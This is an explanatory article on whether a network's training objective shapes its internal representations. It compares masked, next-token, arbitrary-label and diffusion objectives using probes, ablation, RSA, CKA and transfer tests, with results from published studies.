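# Does the training objective shape what a model learns internally?

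## What counts as changing the objective, and how representations are compared

Training a neural network means repeatedly showing it examples, scoring its outputs and adjusting its internal weights to improve the score. The training objective defines what is scored. Most language models learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, while an image classifier learns to name what a photograph shows. To produce an output, the network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations is the network's representation of that input. Two networks can give the same answers from quite different representations, so correct answers alone reveal little about what a network has learned internally.

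Researchers disagree about how much of that internal pattern comes from the objective, and they have defended four answers. The first is that the objective determines the pattern. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models and found that models with the same kind of objective tended to group together, while architecture and size produced no obvious grouping. The second is that the data determine it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found that networks trained on different images resembled each other in their early layers but not in their later ones. The third is that the architecture determines it. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that recurrent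 networks, which read their input one step at a time, clustered by architecture on each of three small tasks. The fourth, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, is that capable models converge on a shared representation whatever their objective or data.

These studies varied different things and measured the outcome in different ways, so their results do not directly contradict one another. Weighing the results requires a definition of what counts as changing the objective and a way to tell whether two representations differ.

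### Where the objective ends and the data begin

The training objective is the loss that training minimises or the reward that it maximises, together with the targets used to compute it. The data are the particular texts, photographs or other examples that the network receives as input, and how many there are. The architecture is the network's layers, their width, and the rules for how the network can use one part of the input when processing another. The optimiser is the procedure that uses the loss or reward to change the weights, along with settings such as the step size and the number of steps.

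Labels can be counted as part of the data or part of the objective. Suppose a collection of animal photographs has labels such as "dog" and "bird", and every "dog" label is replaced with the dog's breed. The pictures and the loss formula stay the same, but the network is now penalized for confusing a beagle with a boxer. An engineer who keeps the labels in the dataset file would probably call this new data. Under the definition above it is a new objective, because the loss scores the network's predictions against the labels.

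Adding a picture to the input is harder to place. A language model that trains on text alone learns an estimate of $p(\text{text})$. Put a photograph beside each caption and the model learns $p(\text{text} \mid \text{image})$, with the loss formula and the targets both as they were. By the definition, only the data have changed. Yet the best possible predictor is now a different function. The lowest average loss that a text-only model can reach is the entropy of the text, $H(T)$, which measures how unpredictable the words are. With the image $V$ in view, that floor drops to

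$$H(T \mid V) = H(T) - I(T;V),$$

where $I(T;V)$, the mutual information, is the amount that the picture reveals about the words. After "the ball is", text alone leaves several colours open and a photograph of the ball settles the matter. The unchanged loss therefore begins to reward a link between colour words and pixels. If an experimenter shuffles the pictures, so that each caption sits beside a random photograph, $I(T;V)$ falls to zero and the best predictor ignores the pictures altogether. Shuffling is for that reason a useful control: it keeps the extra input and takes away the extra information.

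### What five common losses reward

In the formulas below, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the network assigns.

Next-token prediction adds up a penalty at every position $t$ of a text $x$:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

It rewards the model for keeping information from the earlier text that helps predict what follows, and lets the model discard the rest.

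Masked language modelling hides a set $M$ of positions and scores only those:

$$L = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

It rewards combining clues from both sides of a gap and lets the model discard details of the visible text that don't help fill the gap.

Classification scores a single label $y$ for the whole input:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A classification objective rewards the model for telling classes apart and lets it discard any differences within a class, such as a dog's pose or the lawn behind it.

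A contrastive objective works on pairs. Each item $i$ has a matching partner, for instance a second crop of the same photograph or the caption that belongs to it. With $z_i$ for the representation of the item, $z_i^+$ for that of its partner, $s$ for a similarity score and $\tau$ for a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near misses, a common form is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s(z_i, z_j^+)/\tau)}$$

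where the sum runs over the partners of all the items in the batch. It rewards whatever the two partners share and other items lack, and lets the model discard what differs between partners: the colour tint, if the second crop has a random tint, or the background, if captions never mention it.

Reconstruction asks the network to rebuild its input, or a hidden part of it, as $\hat{x}$:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

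It rewards accuracy in proportion to the number of pixels involved, so the model can discard small details that barely affect the total, even when they matter a great deal to a human viewer.

The first three losses share one formula, the negative log probability of a target given a context. They differ in the target and in the information available to the network. If the formula alone defined the objective, predicting the next word and naming a dog breed would count as the same objective.

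The training loss determines what information a network must keep to score well, but the network may also keep a fair amount that it could discard. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues made a linguistic property useless for the training task by giving every training example the same value of it. The property could still appear in the representations.

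### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a small classifier used to test whether one model's activations encode a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun. The experimenter freezes the trained network, runs labelled inputs through it and records the activations $h$ at some layer. The probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, is then trained to predict the property from weighted sums of those activations. If it does well on new inputs, the activations encode the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that classes became steadily easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

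Belinkov points out that a probe accuracy of 87.8 could be high or low depending on what one compares it with. A probe can decode a good deal of information about the input even from a network with random weights, so any claim that an objective taught the network something needs an untrained copy as a baseline. High accuracy may also come from what the probe itself learned. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, devised a control task with random labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity, which is a good reason to keep probes simple. But a linear probe can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

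### Decodable is not the same as used

Probing leaves open whether the network does anything with what the probe finds. Projection ablation tests this by taking the information away. If $w$ is the direction along which the probe reads the property, the experimenter replaces each $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w,$$

which has nothing left along $w$, and lets the network carry on from there. If the output suffers, the network depended on that direction.

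Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property along another. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore kept training probes and removing the directions they found until the last probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the representations from which BERT, a masked language model from 2018, predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The input included the words BERT had to predict, so its starting accuracy was high.

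| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction before (%) | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Grammatical dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

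Removing information about where phrases start did not hurt word prediction at all, even though a probe could identify phrase starts 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than the random control. The evidence that dependency information is important for word prediction is less convincing than Elazar and colleagues suggest, because randomly removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations damaged the model almost as severely.

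If removing a property from a layer has no effect, the model may still have used it earlier. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them at the end, so removing them from the final layer tests only whether they are used from then on. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates removal methods by completeness, meaning whether the property is fully removed, and selectivity, which here means whether everything else is left intact. A property can look unused if its removal is incomplete, and indispensable if the method also damages other information.

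The mismatch also runs in the other direction. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a representation of each, plus one summary token that it uses to produce the answer. Huang and Chang copied activations from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one. In the middle layers, copying the patch of a shape that both images contained flipped the answer from one to two, although probes recovered the count only weakly from such patches. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect. The evidence comes from a single model and artificial pictures, though the pattern held over 20 image pairs.

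A larger language model shows a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into thousands of separate features. Some features weighed heavily in the probe and, according to a gradient calculation, also affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing these flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The contrast shrank to 12% against 9% when features were ranked on one half of the data and tested on the other, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, still lists probes among the field's most widely used tools, but treats their results as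 correlational evidence.

If two models differ in their objective and a probe finds some property in only one of them, the objective has changed what the activations contain. Finding out whether it has also changed how the model works requires an intervention.

### Comparing two whole representations

Unlike probes, representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not need a property chosen in advance. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes RSA as characterising a representation by the distances between the responses to a set of stimuli. Two models are alike if they place the same stimuli close together and the same stimuli far apart.

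A small example shows the steps. Two toy models each represent four words, "dog", "wolf", "chair" and "tree", with two activations. In both models the first activation separates household things (dog, chair) from outdoor things (wolf, tree), and the second separates animals from non-animals. Model A gives the household distinction a width of 3 and the animal distinction a width of 4:

dog (0, 0), wolf (3, 0), chair (0, 4), tree (3, 4).

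Model B has the widths the other way round:

dog (0, 0), wolf (4, 0), chair (0, 3), tree (4, 3).

The next step is to measure the straight-line distance between every pair of words within each model.

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 3 | 4 |
| dog–chair | 4 | 3 |
| dog–tree | 5 | 5 |
| wolf–chair | 5 | 5 |
| wolf–tree | 4 | 3 |
| chair–tree | 3 | 4 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns. Both have a mean of 4, so the deviations are (−1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1) for A and (0, −1, 1, 1, −1, 0) for B. The products of the paired deviations sum to 2. The squared deviations sum to 4 in each column, so the correlation is $2/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.5$.

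Linear probes for "animal" and "household" would each score 100% on both models, so the models are identical by that test. Their RSA score is 0.5 because model A separates the words mainly by kind and model B mainly by setting. A training objective could easily change which distinctions dominate in this way while leaving the same information in place.

RSA is designed to ignore some differences. Rotating model A's points, or multiplying every activation by ten, doesn't change the proportions between the distances, so the correlation stays the same. This is desirable because two training runs may well spread the same layout over different units.

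Centered kernel alignment (CKA) rests on the same idea. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. In its usual linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts it among the most widely used measures of its kind. For the toy models it comes to 288/337, or about 0.85. So the same four points per model yield 0.5 on one measure and 0.85 on the other, and a score from one study means little beside a score from another that used a different measure.

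Older measures ignore any reversible linear transformation, including stretching one direction and squashing another. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure gives the same result for any representation with at least as many independent directions as there are test inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. The measure they brought to the study of neural networks, CKA, was chosen to ignore only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

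CKA has weaknesses too. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and retrained it to make its layers look as similar to one another as possible under CKA, then as dissimilar as possible. Its accuracy barely changed, at 85.5% and 85.4% respectively. They also showed that moving a single data point far enough away can lower the score. High scores can mislead as well, since the early layers of a properly trained network scored as rather similar to those of a network trained on random labels and even to those of an untrained one. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and many of the distortions in their experiments were deliberate. They recommend using several measures and being clear about what each one picks up.

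The choice of similarity measure can affect how much training objectives appear to matter. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) grouped 35 vision models into families by architecture and style of training, then tested how clearly each measure separates the families. They scored separation with d′, the gap between average similarity within a family and average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95 and linear CKA 3.91. Linear predictivity, which fits the best linear map from one model's activations to the other's, scored 2.09, and SVCCA, an older and more permissive measure, scored 1.02. A researcher who uses permissive measures will therefore tend to conclude that training recipes matter less. Wu and colleagues treat strong separation as the sign of a good measure,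 which assumes that the families differ internally, so their ranking cannot also prove that they do.

### Transfer tests

A transfer test measures how useful a trained network's representation is for a new task. The experimenter either trains a small classifier on the network's frozen activations or continues training all the weights on the new task. Comparing the final accuracy with that of a network that starts from random weights shows how much the original training helped.

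Transfer is the closest of these measures to what people want from a model, but its results are the hardest to trace to a cause. If the network's weights keep changing during training on the new task, the network may learn features at that stage that the experimenter credits to the original training. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* similarly distinguishes whether a model can learn to use a property through fine-tuning from whether it already uses that property. Transfer also depends on the new task. A classifier trained on dog breeds may do well on cat breeds and badly on counting, so the average over a set of tasks depends on which tasks were chosen.

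### What a matched comparison must hold fixed

Publicly available models usually differ in several ways at once. Among the 64 models that Ciernik and colleagues compared, only those with image-and-text objectives had trained on the very largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs, was a supervised classifier. If such groups differ internally, the objective or the data could equally be the cause, as Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge. Wu and colleagues compared only models trained on ImageNet-1k, a smaller collection. This keeps the training images the same, but the optimiser settings and the length of training can still vary.

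A matched comparison of objectives changes only the loss or its targets, and keeps the training inputs, architecture, number of weights, optimiser and amount of training the same. Both models must also be measured at the same layer, with the same test inputs and the same probe. These conditions can't always be met together. A next-token model must not see later words, or it could copy the answer, while a masked model needs to see both sides of the gap, so changing the objective also means a small change to the architecture. Masked training also scores only the hidden positions, so a masked model gets fewer scored predictions than a next-token model trained on the same amount of text. An experimenter can equalise either the amount of text or the number of scored predictions, and should report which.

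The remaining difference is chance. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with different activations. Suppose two models trained on different objectives have a CKA of 0.70. If two models trained on the same objective with different seeds score 0.95, changing the objective probably had an effect, but if they score 0.72, it may have had almost none. Distinguishing these cases requires training several seeds per objective and comparing the similarity between objectives with the similarity within them. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learn more similar representations, so repeated runs are most needed in narrow networks, which also take the least compute to retrain.

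## Predicting masked words, next words or arbitrary labels from the same text

Text suits matched comparisons of objectives because an experimenter can compute many different targets from the same sentences. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compares six-layer transformers, each trained on one of three objectives: translating English into German, predicting the next English word, or recovering hidden English words. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one representation for each word of its input and updates all of them at every layer, using information from the other words.

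All three models were trained on the English side of the same 5.8 million sentence pairs and started from the same random weights. The findings held when Voita and colleagues repeated the experiment with other seeds, with French, and with up to 38 million pairs. The models were not perfectly matched, however, because the masked model trained for a million steps while the others trained until they stopped improving. The next-word model also had access only to the preceding words, while the other two had access to the whole sentence.

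### What happens to the input word, layer by layer

Before the first layer, a word's representation contains only the word's identity and position. Voita and colleagues estimated how much of the identity remains in higher layers. They collected five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words, sorted their representations at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between the cluster and the word.

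In the next-word model, this information fell steadily from layer to layer. The top layer has to predict the following word, so the current word matters there only as far as it helps with that prediction. The decline was much more gradual in the translation model. The part that generates the German sentence needs the identities of the English words, so the objective puts little pressure on the network to discard them.

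In the masked model, unlike the other two, information about the word fell through the lower layers and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues interpret the fall as the network blending a word with its context, and the recovery as the network reconstructing the particular word it must output. To check this, they examined positions where they had replaced the input word with a random one, so that input and target differed. At those positions, information about the input fell with depth while information about the target rose.

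Grammatical information changed across layers in a similar way. For occurrences of a word, Voita and colleagues found the most similar representations at the same layer and checked whether these shared its CCG supertag, a label for what a word can combine with on its left and right. In the next-word model, information about the left-hand part of the tag built up first, then was lost as information about the right-hand part formed. In the masked model, the tag had less influence on similarity in the upper layers than in the middle. Probing a single layer could therefore favour either objective, depending on the layer.

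Voita and colleagues also compared whole representations and found that changing the objective made a much larger difference than changing the random seed. Their measure, a refinement of the permissive SVCCA, would tend to understate differences. They applied it to more than 100,000 word occurrences with 512 activations each, which avoids the failure that Kornblith and colleagues proved for layers with more activations than there are test examples. The translation and masked models were closer to each other than to the next-word model, perhaps because both could use every word in the sentence when updating a given word. But they still differed from each other, which this shared attention pattern can't explain.

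Masked training changes both the input and the prediction target, but one difference between the models turned out to come from the corrupted input alone. Rare words had an extreme influence on the representations of other words in the first layer of the translation model and throughout the next-word model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When Voita and colleagues retrained the translation and next-word models with 10% of their input words replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared.

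### Labels with no linguistic purpose

If the target shapes the representation, a target with no apparent connection to grammar should produce a network that knows less grammar. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, tested this by training BERT with five objectives on the same 2.7 billion word pieces from books and Wikipedia. Two of the objectives had a linguistic motivation:

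- Masked language modelling, in which the network recovers the hidden word.
- Manipulated word detection, in which it spots words that the experimenters have shuffled within the text or replaced with random ones.

The other three still hid words but asked for something that a person would find odd or impossible:

- The hidden word's first character, out of 29 classes.
- The sum of the numerical codes of the word's characters, modulo 5 (the "character-sum" target below).
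- A label from 0 to 4 that the experimenters assigned at random.

Alajrami and Aletras then trained probes for nine properties of sentences. The table shows the percentage accuracy for five of them at each network's best layer. It also shows each network's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on those tasks. The untrained network is a baseline from earlier work by Jawahar and colleagues.

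| Training target | Parse-tree depth | Swapped neighbouring words | Subject singular or plural | Noun or verb replaced | Sentence length | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word | 41.5 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 79.8 |
| Manipulated words | 45.2 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 59.6 | 92.9 | 79.8 |
| First character | 43.4 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 56.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| Character sum | 43.3 | 82.7 | 89.1 | 54.0 | 92.9 | 75.2 |
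| Random label | 39.6 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 50.4 | 95.0 | 56.4 |
| None (untrained) | 29.8 | 50.1 | 67.4 | 50.6 | 92.5 | – |

The character-sum network matched or beat the ordinary masked model on several probes. Alajrami and Aletras conclude that the objective may have little effect on what a model learns about linguistic properties, and suggest that the data and model size matter more.

The character sum is less arbitrary than it looks. Consider "the dogs ___ barking". The character codes of "is" add up to 220, which leaves 0 when divided by 5, while those of "are" add up to 312, which leaves 2. A network that registers the plural subject can therefore make a better guess at the label. In general, if $f$ turns a hidden word $w$ into a label $y$, and $c$ is the visible context, the best possible prediction is

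$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{w:\, f(w) = y} p(w \mid c).$$

Any clue that helps the network distinguish words with different labels lowers the loss. The character-sum target is a coarser version of the masked-word target, and a network can get better at predicting it by learning much the same things about language.

A label with five classes carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information and one with 29 classes at most 4.9, while a whole word can carry more. A random label is unrelated to the text, so it can't be predicted from context. The GLUE averages of the four networks trained on hidden words follow this order, as do those of two smaller versions of BERT that Alajrami and Aletras trained. Scores on the probe for replaced nouns and verbs, which depends on knowing which word fits a sentence, also follow it. The masked model scored 11.7 points above guessing on this probe and the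 character-sum model only 4.0.

Some objectives also had more specific effects. Manipulated word detection, which trains a network to notice words out of place, scored highest on the probe for swapped neighbouring words, nearly five points above masked modelling. The average differences between objectives are small partly because they include probes such as sentence length, on which even an untrained network scores 92.5%.

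The results from smaller networks are a stronger reason to doubt the probes. In the full-size BERT, the network trained on random labels averaged 67.3% over the nine probes, against 76.4% for the masked model. The scores were 72.2% and 74.1% in the eight-layer version, and 71.9% and 73.3% in the four-layer version. Learning grammar doesn't help a network predict random labels, so probes that barely separate it from a masked model are probably measuring something other than what the network learned from its objective.

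The probes could easily have learned part of the tasks themselves, since each was a multi-layer network rather than a linear classifier and had 100,000 labelled sentences to learn from. The untrained baseline covers only the full-size BERT, so it doesn't show how well the probes would do on small untrained networks. Alajrami and Aletras also didn't remove any property from the activations to test whether the networks used it.

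Both explanations are therefore partly right. Models seem to learn much of the same grammar from different targets computed from hidden words, even when the computation looks silly, because predicting these targets well depends on the same clues. They learn far less from a target unrelated to the text, at least in the full-size network. But these probes are not sensitive enough to rank the useful targets.

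The suggestion that data and model size matter more than the training objective is less well supported than the experiment's results. Alajrami and Aletras did not vary the data. Using the four-layer version of BERT instead of the full-size one lowered the masked model's GLUE score by 5.1 points, while training the full-size model to predict character sums instead of masked words lowered it by 4.6.

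### Next words against masked words in larger models

The two objectives that matter most in practice are masked language modelling and next-token prediction. Voita and colleagues suspected that masked modelling gives the better starting point for other tasks, because the top layers of a next-word model don't fully represent either the current word or the words to come. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) compared the two objectives as starting points on a far larger scale. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and ran more than 15,000 rounds of further training and evaluation.

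The main comparison used 15 models, each trained on 100 billion tokens (word pieces) of English web text. All saw the same samples in the same order for 42,000 steps, and models of the same size shared an architecture, optimiser and step-size schedule. At each size, one model learned to predict the next token and four learned to predict masked tokens, with 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the tokens masked. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training all the weights further on each new task. For each task, they tried six step sizes, kept the best and repeated the procedure with five seeds.

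The table compares next-token models with masked models trained with 40% of tokens hidden. Each score is an average over three datasets, and a perfect score is 100.

| Task type | 210M masked | 210M next-token | 610M masked | 610M next-token | 1B masked | 1B next-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Labelling names in text | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
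| Answering questions from a passage | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Finding relevant documents | 75.8 | 72.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

Masked training did clearly better than next-word training on sentence classification and question answering, and better by a smaller margin on retrieval. The two objectives were practically equal on labelling names. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising a name or a type of word depends less on context from both sides, though they did not test this explanation.

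The average for question answering exaggerates the usual gap between masked and next-token models because the next-token models almost completely failed on one of its three datasets, ReCoRD. In that dataset, the model has to fill a blank in a question with a name from a news passage, and the next-token models scored 1.2, 0.4 and 4.9 at the three sizes. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the largest masked model scored 79.9, compared with 70.5 for the next-token model.

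### Fewer examples or fewer predictions?

Early in training, the next-token models scored higher than the masked ones. After 5,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter next-token model scored 78.6 on sentence classification and 65.2 on retrieval, compared with 72.5 and 54.5 for the masked model of the same size. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that next-token training uses data more efficiently, which could matter for languages with little written text.

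Much of the next-token model's lead probably comes from masked training scoring fewer predictions. Only 40% of the masked model's tokens were hidden, so in 10,000 steps it made about as many scored predictions as a next-token model makes in 4,000. At that point it scored 81.4 on sentence classification and 66.3 on retrieval, higher than the next-token model after 5,000 steps. It was also ahead on question answering and, very slightly, on labelling names. The next-token model therefore learned more from the same amount of text, but not from the same number of scored predictions. The masked model needed twice as many steps and twice as much text to reach these scores, so next-token training still has a practical advantage when data is scarce.

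### Training on one objective and then the other

Training a model on next-token prediction before masked modelling can improve on masked modelling alone, which suggests that the two objectives lead to compatible representations. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split 42,000 training steps between the two in different proportions, always with next-token prediction first. For the 610-million-parameter model, spending a quarter of the steps on next-token prediction was the best mixture on every task type, though the mixtures were nearly level on retrieval. Compared with masked modelling alone, it raised scores from 87.0 to 87.9 on sentence classification, from 92.2 to 93.1 on labelling names and from 62.8 to 67.8 on question answering.

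The gain in question answering is hard to interpret. An even split between the objectives scored 59.5, below masked training alone, while masked training with 20% of tokens hidden instead of 40% scored 65.0. Each setting had only one training run from scratch. The five seeds cover only the later fine-tuning, so they do not show how much two from-scratch runs with the same settings would differ.

Results were steadier when training started from finished models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took two finished 610-million-parameter models, one trained on next-token prediction and the other on masked modelling, and trained both for another 22,000 steps on masked modelling. The former next-token model then scored higher on sentence classification (88.4 against 87.5) and on labelling names. It was about level on retrieval and one point behind on question answering. It had caught up with a model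 trained only on masked words, even though masked words made up only about a third of its own training. Most of what it learned from next-token prediction must have remained useful under the new objective.

The recovery also took time. The next-token model's question-answering score rose from 42.1 to 47.9 after 2,000 extra steps, to 63.2 after 12,000 and to 66.6 after 22,000. Its deficit therefore reflected more than a brief adjustment to a new format.

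*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found a more lasting effect of the first objective. Its Ettin suite contains pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has an encoder, trained to predict masked words and used to represent whole texts, and a decoder, trained to predict the next token and used to write. The two share the same data, architecture and training recipe, and were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. As usual, the encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders at generating text.

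Weller and colleagues then trained finished models on the opposite objective, for 50 billion tokens in most cases. An encoder with 400 million parameters still beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder converted this way on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On generative tasks, the smaller original decoder beat the larger converted encoder.

The two studies used almost the same amount of conversion training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues converted their models for 22,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, after a first stage of 100 billion tokens, whereas the first stage in Ettin was around 2 trillion tokens. The simplest explanation for the differing results is that a longer first stage takes longer to overwrite. However, the conversion recipes also differed. When converting decoders, Weller and colleagues had the network predict each hidden word from the representation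 of the word before it, and they gave their 1-billion-parameter models only about a third of the conversion training because they lacked the computing power for more.

### The loss and the attention pattern change together

Both of these large comparisons vary the attention pattern along with the loss, so neither isolates the effect of the loss. A next-token model must use causal attention, in which each word can draw only on earlier ones, while the masked models used bidirectional attention, which also draws on later words. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues say their study examines both the objective and the attention pattern, and they attribute the advantage of masked models largely to training with context from both sides. Weller and colleagues list the same two differences between their encoders and decoders.

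Training a network to predict masked words under causal attention, where it sees only the words to the left, would help separate the effect of the attention pattern from that of the prediction target, but this experiment is missing. If the network performed like a next-token model, the attention pattern would be the main cause of the gap, and if it performed like an ordinary masked model, the target would be.

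Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned all their models with bidirectional attention, for at most 1,000 steps per task. The next-token models had never used bidirectional attention before, so their scores reflect both what they had learned and how quickly they could adjust to the change.

The smaller experiments better separate the effect of the training target from that of the attention pattern. All five BERT objectives used bidirectional attention, as did the translation encoder and the masked model of Voita and colleagues, so the target made a difference even with the attention pattern fixed. We still don't know how much of the larger gap between encoders and decoders comes from the target.

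### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models have offered another comparison since 2025. A masked diffusion model trains on texts with varying proportions of their words hidden and learns to restore the missing words. It generates text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps. The objective is close to masked language modelling, but the trained model can generate text, as a next-token model can.

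*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a small experiment comparing a next-token model with a masked diffusion model, using the same data, training steps, batch size, model dimensions, optimiser and hardware. The next-token model learned faster but began to overfit earlier, fitting its training text at the expense of new text. Across 1,000 generated samples, 93.4% of the diffusion model's openings were unique, compared with 3.3% for the next-token model, but the diffusion model's text was less fluent. These results don't show whether the networks differed internally.

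Diffusion models also have a reputation for learning more from repeated passes over limited text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes this mainly to token dropout, the random removal of input words, rather than to the diffusion objective. Next-token models trained with dropout and weight decay, which discourages large weights, were at least as efficient. Voita and colleagues similarly found that, for rare words, corrupting the input was enough to remove an apparent difference between objectives.

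*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal representations of three larger models. Qwen2.5 was trained on next tokens, LLaDA was trained on diffusion from the start, and Dream was trained on diffusion starting from Qwen2.5's weights. In LLaDA, the first 13 or so layers changed the representations very little, while Qwen2.5 and Dream changed them throughout. When Goel and colleagues bypassed six layers, LLaDA retained 94% of its score on school mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 retained 6%.

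Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's spare layers to its objective, but LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in developer and training data, and LLaDA was the only model of its kind in the comparison. The similarity between Dream and Qwen2.5 is more informative because they share starting weights. By this measure, diffusion training largely preserved the existing organisation.

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) is the best-controlled study of internal layers in this group. It compares two such pairs, Qwen2.5 with Dream and LLaMA-2 with its diffusion-trained descendant DiffuLLaMA, all with about 7 billion parameters. Two of the test tasks need only the preceding text. In one, the model identifies who received an object in a short story, and in the other it names a year later than a given year. The remaining tasks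 depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given integers to reach a target number, and in infilling, it supplies a phrase that fits the text on both sides.

For each task, Kong and colleagues used 500 examples that both members of a pair solved, so a difference in success could not explain a difference inside. They prepared a second version of each prompt with the decisive information changed, and used gradients to estimate how much every connection between the network's components contributed to the change in output. After keeping the 1,000 strongest connections in each model, they calculated their average depth,

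$$\frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l},$$

where $A_l$ is the total contribution at layer $l$. They also measured overlap as the number of connections that both models kept, divided by the number that either kept.

| Task | Qwen2.5 → Dream, average layer | Overlap | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA, average layer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.193 | 18.2 → 19.8 | 0.088 |
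| A later year | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.290 | 17.3 → 11.7 | 0.054 |
| Countdown | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.008 | 17.1 → 5.3 | 0.032 |
| Infilling | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.225 | 13.1 → 3.9 | 0.018 |

On the tasks that depend on the whole sequence, the most important connections moved about nine to twelve layers earlier in both pairs, but on the story task they moved slightly later. The shift persisted across resampled prompts and different numbers of retained connections. Kong and colleagues report that disabling the structures they identified gave evidence that those structures are important to the tasks.

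The overlap figures are weaker evidence than the change in depth. Kong and colleagues say the diffusion models largely preserved the inherited pathways, or changed them only modestly, on tasks that need only the preceding text. But Qwen2.5 and Dream shared about 320 of their 1,000 strongest connections on the story task (an overlap of 0.193), fewer than they shared on infilling.

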